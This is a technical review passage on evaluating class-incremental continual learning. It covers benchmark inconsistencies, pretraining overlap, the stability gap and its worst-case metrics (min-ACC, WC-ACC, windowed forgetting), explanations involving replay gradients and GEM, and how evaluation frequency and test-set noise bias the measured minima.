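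The usual memory budget for 100 classes is 2,000 stored images. iCaRL divides it equally among the classes seen so far, which gives 200 images per class after the first ten classes and 20 after all hundred. Other papers store 20 per class from the start, so they end with the same memory but have far fewer images to replay early on. With iCaRL's method, the second task has 500 images of each new class and 200 of each old one, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, which rises to about 22 to 1 by the tenth task. With a constant 20 images per class, the ratio is 25 to 1 throughout. *Rethinking Class-Incremental Learning from a Dynamic Imbalanced Learning Perspective* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions with iCaRL and found that accuracy dropped as this ratio rose. Dividing a fixed budget among the classes seen so far should therefore help average incremental accuracy more than final accuracy.

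Counting only stored images also favours methods that store extra networks. In the survey, DER, which adds a network for every task, scored 9.1 points higher than iCaRL when both stored 2,000 images. Each network takes up as much memory as about 603 CIFAR images. When iCaRL stored 7,431 images, which made the total memory equal, DER's lead fell to 1.7 points.

### Image counts and the several versions of ImageNet-100

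CIFAR-100 is the same dataset in every paper, with 500 training and 100 test images per class, but some researchers set aside part of the training images for tuning. Khan and colleagues, for example, train on 45,000 images and keep 5,000 for validation. The datasets drawn from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, are easier to confuse with one another.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size in pixels | Training images | Test images |
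|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet-100, usual version | 100 | 224 × 224 after cropping | about 129,000 | 5,000 |
| ImageNet-100, alternative version | 100 | 224 × 224 after cropping | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 84 × 84 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Wang and colleagues report exactly 129,395 training images and 5,000 test images for the usual version of ImageNet-100. *CTP* (2023) rounds the training figure to 130,000, while Roy, Verma and colleagues (2023) give about 120,000 in *Exemplar-Free Continual Transformer with Convolutions*. Qin and colleagues describe the alternative version, which has 1,000 training and 300 test images per class. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training images and 50 official validation images per class, so most likely the usual version tests on the validation images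 and the alternative takes its test images from the training set. A ten-class task has 500 test images in the usual version and 3,000 in the alternative, which affects how precisely accuracy on the worst task can be measured.

Papers also choose the 100 classes differently. The survey takes the first 100 after a random shuffle, and *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning* (2021) samples 100 at random with the seed 1993. Masana and colleagues describe theirs as the first 100 classes of ImageNet and do not mention a shuffle. Without a shuffle, the first 100 classes in ImageNet's standard numbering are all animals, which would make the set more uniform and probably harder. *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory* (2021) uses a random sample that includes food, vehicles and clothes. Outside continual learning, *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive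 Representations* (2021) prints two lists, ImageNet-100 and ImageNet-100B, that have no class in common. Many papers do not print a list. *SPARCL*, for example, only calls its version the subset commonly used in class-incremental learning.

Older ImageNet results may also measure accuracy differently. Rebuffi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five best guesses. After a first task of ten classes, random guessing scores 50% on that measure. The survey's main comparisons use only the single best guess.

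Mini-ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet are separate datasets. *Few-Shot Incremental Learning with Continually Evolved Classifiers* (2021) describes Mini-ImageNet as 600 images in each of 100 classes, and uses it to test learning from five images per new class. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes and lower-resolution images. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) puts results from both in the same columns of a table headed Tiny-ImageNet. It marks the Mini-ImageNet results in grey and explains that they come from twenty tasks instead of twenty-five, but a reader copying a number could easily miss this.

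### Overlap with pretraining data

Pretraining raises scores on these benchmarks more than most continual-learning methods do. In the survey, L2P finished ten CIFAR-100 tasks at 83.4%, while the best method trained from scratch finished at 58.7%. L2P started from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes. The survey calls the comparison unfair because the pretrained network already had the features L2P needs. It also leaves L2P out of its ImageNet tests, on the grounds that training it step by step on classes it had already seen would be meaningless.

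CIFAR-100 has much the same problem, because a network pretrained on all 1,000 classes of standard ImageNet has already been trained on many of the "new" classes, or similar ones, before the first task begins. Kim and colleagues removed every ImageNet class similar or identical to one in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. According to *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025), they removed 389 classes and pretrained a network on the remaining 611.

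Overlap makes forgetting look milder, because a frozen or nearly frozen network keeps features it never had to learn during the sequence. It also makes a low minimum-task score harder to interpret, because the worst task may contain the classes that pretraining covered least, and its position in the sequence could have little to do with its score. Testing the pretrained network on every task before the sequence starts, as *DSCA* does, would help separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of position.

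Stricter remedies limit which classes the network sees in pretraining. *When Prompt-based Incremental Learning Does Not Meet Strong Pretraining* uses the first 50 classes as the pretraining data for methods that need a pretrained network, so these methods start with no knowledge of the other 50. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) includes a test on CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories and requires a network that has never seen the 100 narrower classes. Both restrictions make the results easier to interpret, but they rule out the large pretrained models that many current methods are designed for. For example, Qin and colleagues build on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web, and overlapping classes are hard to remove from such a collection.

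### Which measures recent papers report

Li and colleagues describe average accuracy after the last task and average incremental accuracy as standard measures. Qin and colleagues report both, as "Last" and "Avg", for five splits of CIFAR-100 and five of ImageNet-100.

Reporting both Avg and Last is clearly better than reporting only Avg. On CIFAR-100 with 50 classes first and then steps of five, the new method by Qin and colleagues and ADAM-Adapter have almost the same Avg, 83.41% and 83.38%, but their Last figures are 80.2% and 76.9%.

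Papers that use the name Split-CIFAR-100 more often pair the final average with a measure of lost accuracy. *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026), *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* and Shanbhag and colleagues report forgetting, while *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports backward transfer and learning accuracy. Across its experiments, *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses five measures, none of them a minimum: final average accuracy, average incremental accuracy, forgetting, backward transfer and forward transfer.

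On the twenty-task version of CIFAR-100, Shanbhag and colleagues' method reached a final accuracy of 61.59%, and an earlier method, BCSR, reached 61.60%. Forgetting was 11.1 points for their method and 5.1 for BCSR. Readers cannot tell from these figures which final model performs worse on its weakest task.

A few recent papers report more than Last and Avg accuracy. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the final accuracy on each of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, so readers can find the lowest. With plain training and no countermeasure to forgetting, these accuracies range from 8.0% to 12.3%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports average minimum accuracy and worst-case accuracy, which combines that minimum with accuracy on the current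 task. Its class-incremental tests use CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, and its CIFAR-100 test keeps the labels fixed while the images change, so its figures can't be compared with the Last and Avg results that most papers report for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100.

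## The stability gap and the worst-case measures proposed with it

De Lange and colleagues (ICLR 2023) found the stability gap, a temporary drop in accuracy on old tasks, by testing replay, GEM, LwF and two regularisation methods after every training iteration. The drop often came within the first few iterations of a new task. Min-ACC is one of several measures they proposed to detect it.

De Lange and colleagues are most concerned about safety-critical systems. They add that an attacker who controls the training data could suddenly change the task to make the model fail temporarily.

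### Measures of accuracy between task boundaries

Suppose the model is at iteration t, partway through task k. The two main measures are:

- Average minimum accuracy: min-ACC = (1/(k−1)) · Σ min A(i, n), summed over i = 1 to k−1, where each minimum covers the iterations t_i < n ≤ t
- Worst-case accuracy: WC-ACC = (1/k) · A(k, t) + (1 − 1/k) · min-ACC

A model that learns nothing from the current task can still have a high min-ACC, so WC-ACC adds the accuracy on that task.

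The weights in WC-ACC look uneven, but they give every task the same share, because (1 − 1/k) divided by k−1 is 1/k. Yoo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Proximal Replay*, write the measure as a single sum:

WC-ACC = (1/k) · [A(k, t) + Σ min A(i, n)]

In this form it is easy to prove that WC-ACC cannot exceed average accuracy at a task boundary. At the end of task k, average accuracy is

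ACC = (1/k) · [A(k, t_k) + Σ A(i, t_k)]

The first term in the brackets is the same in both formulas. For each earlier task, t_k is one of the iterations that the minimum covers, so min A(i, n) ≤ A(i, t_k). Adding these inequalities over the earlier tasks gives WC-ACC ≤ ACC. The two are equal only if every earlier task ends at its lowest accuracy.

The proof assumes that both measures use the same test images. In one of De Lange and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, WC-ACC (19.7%) is higher than ACC (19.5%), apparently because they computed ACC on the full test set and WC-ACC on a sample of it.

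Min-ACC and WC-ACC need to know when each task ended. Some data streams have no clear boundaries, and for these De Lange and colleagues propose two measures based on a moving window of w consecutive readings:

- Windowed forgetting: WF(w) = (1/N) · Σ max [A(i, m) − A(i, n)], summed over all N evaluation tasks
- Windowed plasticity: WP(w) = (1/N) · Σ max [A(i, n) − A(i, m)], summed over all N evaluation tasks

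In both, reading m comes before reading n within the same window. Windowed forgetting is the largest fall within any window of the run, averaged over tasks, and windowed plasticity is the largest rise. De Lange and colleagues use windows of 10 and 100 readings. The short window detects only sudden falls, while the long one also detects slower ones.

### A worked example

The following invented run has three tasks. All figures are percentages.

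| | End of task 1 | Lowest during task 2 | End of task 2 | Lowest during task 3 | End of task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 75 |
| Task 2 | – | – | 88 | 50 | 78 |
| Task 3 | – | – | – | – | 87 |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | (75 + 78 + 87) / 3 | 80.0 |
| Forgetting | [(90 − 75) + (88 − 78)] / 2 | 12.5 |
| min-ACC | (30 + 50) / 2 | 40.0 |
| WC-ACC | 87/3 + (2/3) · 40 | 55.7 |
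| min-ACC from boundary readings alone | (75 + 78) / 2 | 76.5 |
| WC-ACC from boundary readings alone | 87/3 + (2/3) · 76.5 | 80.0 |

The learner looks fairly successful with an average accuracy of 80% and 12.5 points of forgetting. But its min-ACC is only 40%, because accuracy on both old tasks was at times far below its final value. Nearly all of this difference disappears if min-ACC is computed only from accuracy measured at task boundaries. WC-ACC then equals ACC, because each old task's lowest boundary accuracy is its last one.

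A low min-ACC doesn't by itself mean that there was a stability gap. If task 1 had fallen to 30% and task 2 to 50% and both had stayed there, min-ACC would still be 40%, although nothing recovered. Subtracting WC-ACC from ACC separates the two cases. By the formulas above,

ACC − WC-ACC = (1/k) · Σ [A(i, t_k) − min A(i, n)],

which is the accuracy that old tasks regained after their lowest point, averaged over all k tasks. In the example it is 24.3 points, from recoveries of 45 points on task 1 and 28 on task 2. In the version without recovery, both ACC and WC-ACC are 55.7% and the difference is zero.

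Windowed forgetting depends on the length of the window. Suppose accuracy on task 3 only rises and the window is long enough to cover any one fall but not two. The largest falls are then 50, 38 and 0 points, with a mean of 29.3. A window covering the whole run also includes the fall on task 1 from 90% to 30%, which raises the mean to 32.7. The newest task contributes a zero in both cases, so the average understates how far the old tasks fell. Windowed plasticity counts the 45-point recovery on task 1 like any other rise, so a method that collapses and quickly relearns can score well.

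### How far replay falls

De Lange and colleagues began by testing replay on four image benchmarks. The longest was Split-MiniImageNet, which divides the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet into 20 tasks of five, in the class-incremental scenario. The network was a small version of ResNet-18, and the replay memory held 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set. Training took about 200 updates per task, each using 128 new images and 128 stored ones. They ran the experiment five times.

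Final average accuracy was 32.9% and final forgetting was 32.3 points. Min-ACC was 0.5%, so almost every old task had at some point lost nearly all its accuracy, and WC-ACC was 4.1%. Windowed forgetting over ten readings was 56.6 points, far more than final forgetting.

They also ran plain fine-tuning on all four benchmarks, and comparing it with replay shows how much replay improves the worst moments. The figures below are percentages.

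| Benchmark | Tasks | min-ACC, replay | min-ACC, fine-tuning | WC-ACC, replay | WC-ACC, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | 5 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 19.7 |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Split-MiniImageNet | 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 4 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 13.7 | 10.2 |

Mini-DomainNet is the only domain-incremental benchmark in the table. Its tasks show the same 126 classes as clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches.

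On Split-MiniImageNet, replay raised the final average accuracy from fine-tuning's 3.3% to 32.9%, but raised WC-ACC by only 0.8 points. On Split-CIFAR10, the two methods had nearly identical WC-ACC. Replay finished far ahead in these runs because its accuracy recovered, while fine-tuning's did not. Replay also prevented most of the temporary loss only on the handwritten digits of Split-MNIST.

De Lange and colleagues chose the learning rate and the weight on stored examples that gave the highest final average accuracy, so that the low minima could not be blamed on a badly tuned method. But they did not tune replay to keep its minima high, and other settings might have produced shallower drops with somewhat lower final accuracy.

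The stability gap also appears when training on each task is short. In an online version of Split-CIFAR10, where the network saw each new image once, replay ended with an average accuracy of 41.8%. Its min-ACC was 0.0% in all five runs, so accuracy on every task except the last fell to zero at least once in each run. On the online version of Split-MNIST, forgetting was only about 5 points, but windowed forgetting over ten readings was nearly 40 points.

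Ordinary forgetting is also an unreliable guide to which tasks suffer the sharpest drops. De Lange and colleagues compared it with windowed forgetting for each old task after each new one. The correlation was 0.86 on Split-MNIST, 0.61 on Split-MiniImageNet and −0.37 on Split-CIFAR10. Some of this mismatch arises because windowed forgetting stays at the largest fall so far, while a task's final accuracy continues to change.

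The gap also appears outside image tasks. De Lange and colleagues found it after every switch when they used replay to train a network to recognise spoken words, two at a time. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) reports it in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The agents were given three versions of a simple balancing problem, which had the same physics but transformed the agent's measurements of the system differently. The study ran four learning algorithms 50 times each. With all four, performance on an earlier version dropped sharply after at least one switch, even though the agents kept practising every earlier version.

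Researchers have also applied min-ACC and WC-ACC to rewards. *ARROW* (2026) rescales each game's score so that 0 is random play and 1 is the level of an agent trained on that game alone. On six Atari games, the paper's own replay method had a positive WC-ACC, while both competing methods had negative values, which is only possible if some scores fell below random play. One competing method had low forgetting, but only because it had hardly learned the games.

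### Task similarity

De Lange and colleagues used rotated handwritten digits to test whether the drop depends on how different the tasks are. Each of the three tasks contained all ten digits. The researchers set the digits at −90 degrees in the first task and rotated them a further 10, 30, 60 or 80 degrees in each later task, depending on the run. They kept the total rotation below 180 degrees so that a 6 would not turn into a 9. The replay memory held 1,000 examples.

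Average accuracy fell by 6.6 points between the smallest and largest rotation, while min-ACC fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. Some of the fall in min-ACC reflects permanent loss. If accuracy on the newest task was the same in both cases, the two older tasks must have ended 9.9 points lower on average with the larger rotation. Deeper temporary drops would then account for the remaining 15 points or so.

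The last step, from 60 to 80 degrees, shows the same difference in two other measures. It added 1.1 points to forgetting but 5.0 points to windowed forgetting over ten readings.

Rotation makes similarity easy to control because it changes the images but not the labels. New classes also change the labels, so the experiment does not establish how the size of the drop would vary with similarity between classes. Dissimilarity does not explain the whole effect either. *Chunking* (2023) divided each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet into ten portions drawn from the same distribution and trained on them in turn. Test accuracy dropped suddenly at the start of new portions with both plain training and replay, except with plain training on CIFAR-10, where the curve was so noisy that it may have hidden the drops.

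### Why accuracy drops and then recovers

De Lange and colleagues explain the pattern through the gradient, the set of slopes that determines how far and in which direction an update moves each weight. They divide it into a part that improves the current task and a part that preserves earlier ones:

∇L = α · ∇L_plasticity + (1 − α) · ∇L_stability

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. For replay, the stability part comes from the stored examples, and the process runs as follows:

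1. By the end of task 1, the network classifies the stored examples almost perfectly. Their loss is close to zero, and so is their gradient.
2. When task 2 starts, the network does badly on the new examples, which produce a large gradient. The first updates serve the new task almost alone.
3. These updates damage the network's performance on task 1. The loss on the stored examples rises, and their gradient grows with it.
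4. The two parts come into balance, and the network relearns task 1 from the stored examples while it goes on learning task 2.

The imbalance in the second step is easy to calculate for the usual loss function. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) point out in *Rehearsal revealed* that the derivative of this loss with respect to the network's output for the correct class is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives to that class. The derivative is −0.01 for a stored image with p = 0.99 and −0.99 for a new image with p = 0.01. The new image therefore has about 99 times as much influence at that output, even if α gives the two images equal weight.

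Verwimp and colleagues also plotted the path of the weights during replay. At first the network took large steps towards the solution that fine-tuning on the new task alone would reach. It then changed direction and took smaller steps, along weights with roughly equal loss on the stored examples. On Split-MNIST, De Lange and colleagues measured the size of the stability gradient directly and found it was small just after a task switch. They conclude that replay preserves old knowledge at least partly by letting the network lose it and learn it again.

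LwF and parameter regularisation fit the explanation even better, because their protection is exactly zero at the start of a task. Before the first update, LwF's saved copy is identical to the current network, so there is no difference in outputs to penalise. EWC and the related method Synaptic Intelligence (SI) use a penalty of the form

(θ − θ*)ᵀ Ω (θ − θ*)

Here θ stands for the current weights, θ* for the weights at the end of the previous task, and Ω for how much each weight mattered to earlier tasks. The gradient of this penalty is zero when θ = θ*, however large Ω is. The first update is therefore the same as in plain fine-tuning, and the penalty only takes effect once the weights have moved.

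De Lange and colleagues tested all three methods on digits rotated by 80 degrees per task and on a task-incremental version of Split-MNIST, where each task had its own output layer. The stability gap appeared in both settings, so providing the task identity does not remove it. Methods that freeze each task's weights, such as PackNet, prevent any drop as long as the task identity is known.

These measurements are consistent with the explanation but do not prove that the imbalance causes the drop. Changing the imbalance in an experiment gives stronger evidence. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) starts the examples of a new task at a weight of zero and raises the weight steadily over a set number of iterations. The temporary drop was much smaller than with an abrupt switch, as the gradient explanation predicts. However, phasing in the new task also makes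 the first steps smaller, which could help for other reasons.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may be another cause. Adam, a widely used one, scales each update using a record of earlier gradients. Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, argue that when training carries this record across a task boundary, Adam scales the first updates for the wrong task and moves the weights abruptly. Their optimizer pulls the weights back towards the previous solution, and pulls harder when they move beyond a set distance. On CIFAR-100 in 50 tasks, it raised the final accuracy of a pretrained network with small trainable additions from 1.3% to 88.8%. The main results cover only final accuracy and forgetting, so they do not show how much of the gain came from shallower temporary drops.

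An outdated record cannot be the only cause, because Pusch and colleagues reset the optimizer at every switch in their main experiments and still found the gap. They also found it in control runs where they kept the record.

*Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) applies the gradient explanation to language models that continue training on medical text. According to the paper, early updates damage the model's ability to follow instructions, so its scores on medical questions first fall and later recover, even though it predicts medical text better throughout.

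### Why GEM does not fit neatly

GEM should be able to avoid the imbalance. It computes the gradient g on the new data and a gradient g_i on the stored examples of each earlier task i, and requires that

⟨g, g_i⟩ ≥ 0 for every earlier task.

The inner product ⟨g, g_i⟩ is negative if the planned update would, to a first approximation, increase the loss on task i. In that case GEM replaces g with the closest vector that satisfies all the conditions. The sign depends only on the angle between the two gradients, so even a very small g_i constrains the update.

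De Lange and colleagues treat GEM's correction, the difference between the substituted gradient and the original, as its stability gradient. On Split-MNIST, this gradient was substantial just after a task switch, unlike replay's, yet GEM's accuracy on old tasks dropped much further than replay's. At some switches, the correction did shrink almost to zero for a few updates, which would let the new task dominate briefly. This only partly explains the larger drop, and they leave the question open.

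The result also conflicts with an earlier argument by Verwimp and colleagues that strictly following the constraint keeps the network in the low-loss region it found for the first task. The network must have left that region if its accuracy on the first task collapsed.

A closer look at the constraint suggests why it can fail at a task boundary. After a step of size η along the corrected gradient g̃, the loss on task i changes by approximately

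−η · ⟨g̃, g_i⟩ + (η²/2) · g̃ᵀ H_i g̃,

where H_i describes how the loss on task i curves. GEM controls only the first term. At the end of a task g_i is close to zero, so this term is close to zero as well, and the second one decides the outcome. Near a minimum the loss curves upwards, which makes the second term positive. A large step can then raise the old task's loss even though it meets GEM's condition. GEM also estimates g_i from a limited number of stored examples, and the direction of a very small gradient is easy to get wrong.

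Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, instead blame GEM's objective. GEM uses the stored examples only to restrict updates, not to train on directly. That could explain why performance on old tasks recovers poorly, but it is less clear why it would deepen the initial drop.

Hess and colleagues added GEM's corrections to ordinary replay to test whether the corrections work better with a different objective. They preregistered the experiments, ran each five times and measured the stability gap with min-ACC.

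| Benchmark | min-ACC, replay | min-ACC, replay with GEM's corrections | Final average, replay | Final average, replay with GEM's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, several passes | 83.1 | 84.1 | 91.9 | 93.7 |
| Rotated digits, one pass | 86.8 | 89.1 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 with shared labels, several passes | 33.2 | 7.2 | 48.6 | 23.9 |

On the rotated digits, min-ACC clearly improved with one pass over the data, but with several passes the gain was barely larger than the uncertainty. In the CIFAR-100 test, where each task contained different members of the same 20 broad categories, GEM's corrections made both measures far worse. A-GEM, a version that needs less computation because it uses one average gradient for all earlier tasks, made no significant difference on any benchmark. Changing the objective alone therefore doesn't make GEM's corrections reliable.

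### The order of averaging and minimising

Min-ACC finds each task's lowest accuracy over time, then averages over tasks. Reversing the order gives a different number. In the worked example, both old tasks reached their lowest accuracy during task 3, but not necessarily at the same iteration. Suppose their accuracies were as follows, and their mean was never lower than in the first row.

| Moment during task 3 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean of the two |
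|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 at its lowest | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Task 2 at its lowest | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| End of the task | 75 | 78 | 76.5 |

We now have three candidates for the worst case. The minimum of minima is 30%, the lowest accuracy on any old task. The mean of minima, or min-ACC, is 40%. The minimum of means is 50%, the lowest average accuracy of any single model on the old tasks, so no model in this run averaged as low as min-ACC.

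During the last task, the three measures always come in this order. The mean of the tasks' minimum accuracies cannot be lower than the smallest of them. At any iteration, each task's accuracy is at least its own minimum, so the mean accuracy is at least the mean of the minima.

The second comparison can fail over the whole sequence because the number of old tasks changes. If task 1 had fallen to 20% during task 2, when it was the only old task, the minimum of means would be 20%, but Min-ACC would be 35%, the mean of 20% and 50%. Anyone reporting a minimum of means should therefore say which tasks and iterations it covers.

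The minimum of means gives the lowest average accuracy on the old tasks at any moment, which is relevant when requests are spread evenly over those tasks. The minimum of minima is relevant when accuracy may never fall below a required level on any task. Min-ACC is a reasonable summary of how far accuracy falls on a typical task, so it is useful for comparing methods, but it does not guarantee anything about a particular task or model.

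WC-ACC adds a further mismatch because it combines the old tasks' lowest accuracies with the newest task's accuracy at the end of its training. In the example, task 3 might still have been at 20% when task 1 was at its lowest. The average over all three tasks would then have been (30 + 70 + 20)/3 = 40%, below the final WC-ACC of 55.7%. Despite its name, the WC-ACC reported at the end of a task is a lower bound on average accuracy only at that point, and the average may have been lower earlier in the task.

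Averaging over tasks can also hide a single collapse. Suppose that, after 20 tasks, 18 of the 19 earlier tasks had a minimum accuracy of 60% and one fell to zero. Min-ACC is 56.8%, the same as if all 19 had a minimum of 56.8%. The lowest of the 19 minima shows the collapse, but it would be zero whether one task collapsed or all of them did.

Averaging over the worst few cases is a compromise between averaging over all of them and reporting only the worst. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) reports the mean forgetting over the worst 20% of classes and the final accuracy of the worst class. In the example with 19 earlier tasks, the mean of the four lowest minima would be 45%, which is noticeably lower than min-ACC, and it would fall further if a second task collapsed.

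Konaté and colleagues take the minimum over classes instead, but only at task boundaries. Their measure can therefore detect a weak class inside a task with a good average, but it misses a class whose accuracy collapses and recovers between boundaries. Measuring at every iteration would detect both. However, a stricter minimum could not separate the methods on benchmarks such as Split-CIFAR10, where min-ACC is already zero. De Lange and colleagues found this for both replay and GEM, although GEM's accuracy on old tasks declined again soon after recovering.

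The weight of min-ACC in WC-ACC grows with the number of tasks, from half with two tasks to 95% with 20. If accuracy on the twentieth task is 10% instead of 90%, WC-ACC and ACC each drop by only 4 points. Reports of WC-ACC therefore need to include accuracy on the newest task to show whether the model is still learning.

When min-ACC is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to WC-ACC despite its large weight, so WC-ACC is mostly the accuracy on the newest task divided by the number of tasks. For replay on Split-MiniImageNet, the min-ACC term is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.5 of the 4.1 points. The other 3.6 come from the newest task, so accuracy on that task must have been about 72%. On Split-CIFAR10, where min-ACC was zero, a WC-ACC of 17.9% implies an accuracy of about 90% on the newest of five tasks. Replay's much higher WC-ACC on Split-CIFAR10 therefore doesn't show that it protected old tasks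 better there.

As with the lowest final task accuracy, the minimum should be computed for each run before averaging over runs. Suppose accuracy on an old task is 70% in two runs, except that it drops to 10% at the fifth iteration after a switch in one run and at the twelfth in the other. The average of the two curves never falls below 40%, although accuracy fell to 10% in both runs. A plotted mean curve can therefore make the drops look shallower than they were.

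These minima don't show how long a drop lasted. Min-ACC also doesn't show how large the drop was relative to the accuracy before it, so *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) divides the drop by the starting accuracy. Average anytime accuracy is more useful for measuring duration because it averages over all iterations. Suppose accuracy on an old task is 80% except during a drop to zero. Over 200 iterations, the average is 76% if the drop lasts ten iterations and 40% if it lasts 100, but the minimum is zero in both cases.

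## How often, and on how many images, accuracy is measured

Min-ACC, the average of each earlier task's lowest accuracy, depends on when accuracy is tested as well as on the model. Tests a hundred iterations apart can miss the lowest point. De Lange and colleagues measured this by running replay on their four benchmarks with evaluation intervals of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 iterations. The table gives min-ACC in per cent, averaged over five runs, with up to 1,000 test images per task.

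| Benchmark | Iterations per task | Interval 1 | Interval 10 | Interval 100 | Interval 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | about 500 | 73.0 | 77.4 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Split-CIFAR10 | about 400 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Split-MiniImageNet | about 200 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 300 | 9.6 | 11.0 | 15.8 | 16.5 |

On Split-MNIST, measuring accuracy every 100 iterations misses most of the stability gap. If accuracy stays low for d iterations and is measured every r iterations from a random starting point, the probability of measuring it while it is low is d/r, or 1 if d is at least r. Measuring every 100 iterations therefore has a 10% chance of detecting a collapse that lasts ten iterations.

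Accuracy is rarely measured at random times, though. If a task lasts 400 iterations and the interval is 100, the measurements may always come 100, 200, 300 and 400 iterations after the switch. They would then miss a collapse in accuracy that recovers within 90 iterations of the switch, at every switch and in every run. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) similarly warns that periodic tests may not represent the model even one step earlier or later.

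On Split-CIFAR10, measuring accuracy at an interval of 100 missed a fall to zero on task 4 in two of the five runs. Only one task came after task 4, so about four readings could have shown the fall, compared with about 16 for task 1. The reported min-ACC has a mean of 2.0% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which would fit zero in three runs and about 5% in the other two. Because min-ACC averages over four earlier tasks here, the lowest recorded accuracy on task 4 in those two runs would have been about 20%.

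The column for 1,000 iterations needs some caution, because that interval is longer than any of the tasks. On Split-MiniImageNet, readings taken only at the ends of tasks would give a WC-ACC close to the final average accuracy of 32.9%. The reported figure is 7.1%, so some readings must have been taken during a drop in accuracy. On Split-CIFAR10, min-ACC is lower at 1,000 than at 100, which is impossible if the sparser readings are a subset of the denser ones from the same runs. The Split-MNIST results for the two intervals are identical in all six measures, including the standard deviations, and this may be due to a copying error.

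### Windows that count readings

Windowed forgetting is the largest fall in accuracy within a window of w readings, so the window covers more training when the interval between readings is longer. With a reading every r iterations, the window spans (w − 1) · r iterations from its first reading to its last. For ten readings, that is 9 iterations at an interval of 1 and 90 at an interval of 10.

On Split-MiniImageNet, windowed forgetting over ten readings rises from 56.6 to 60.9 points when the interval between readings goes from 1 to 10 iterations. This is because the ten readings then span more iterations, not because less frequent testing detects sharper drops. At an interval of 1, a window of 100 readings covers a similar span (99 iterations) and gives 64.6 points. Widening the window therefore adds about 8 points, and skipping nine out of ten readings removes about 4. On Split-CIFAR10,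 the two effects almost cancel (71.1 and 71.0 points).

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use a measure that averages the worst drops from the highest score so far. They say it should be compared only between experiments with the same evaluation frequency. They expect frequency not to bias their other measures as long as performance has no cyclical pattern. A drop at every task switch is a cyclical pattern, so continual learning does not meet that condition.

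### How noise lowers a minimum

Testing more often has a drawback too, because every reading contains sampling error. If a model's true accuracy is p, a test on n random images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 5 points with 100. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, gives the corresponding 95% margins as ±3.1 and ±9.8 points. It describes fewer than 500 test items as too few for choosing between saved versions of a model.

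Those margins apply to a single reading. The lowest of many readings tends to be too low, because it is usually one with a large negative error. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of 200 readings is expected to be about 2.75 standard errors below the true value. The table shows how far below the true value the lowest reading is expected to fall, in percentage points, for a model whose accuracy stays at 50%.

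| Number of readings | 1,000 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| 200 | 4.3 | 13.7 |
| 2,000 | 5.4 | 17.2 |

With 200 readings of 100 images each, a model whose accuracy never changed would appear to have fallen to about 36%. Averaging over tasks or runs does not remove this bias, because it is downward in all of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) criticises the published scores of the CURL method for an upward bias, since each was the highest of ten evaluations.

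Noise biases the measured minimum downward most when accuracy is flat, because any reading can then be the lowest. If accuracy drops sharply for five iterations, only those five readings can be the lowest. Noise therefore lowers the minimum more for a stable method than for one with a sharp drop, which makes the two look more alike.

Sampling noise also accounts for some of the effect of the evaluation interval. On Split-MNIST, where accuracy is mostly above 90%, the bias with 1,000 images is about two points, far less than the 18-point rise in min-ACC. On Mini-DomainNet, accuracy is much lower and min-ACC rises by only 6.9 points. If De Lange and colleagues drew new test images for each reading there, and accuracy was otherwise flat at about 17%, noise alone could produce around half of that rise.

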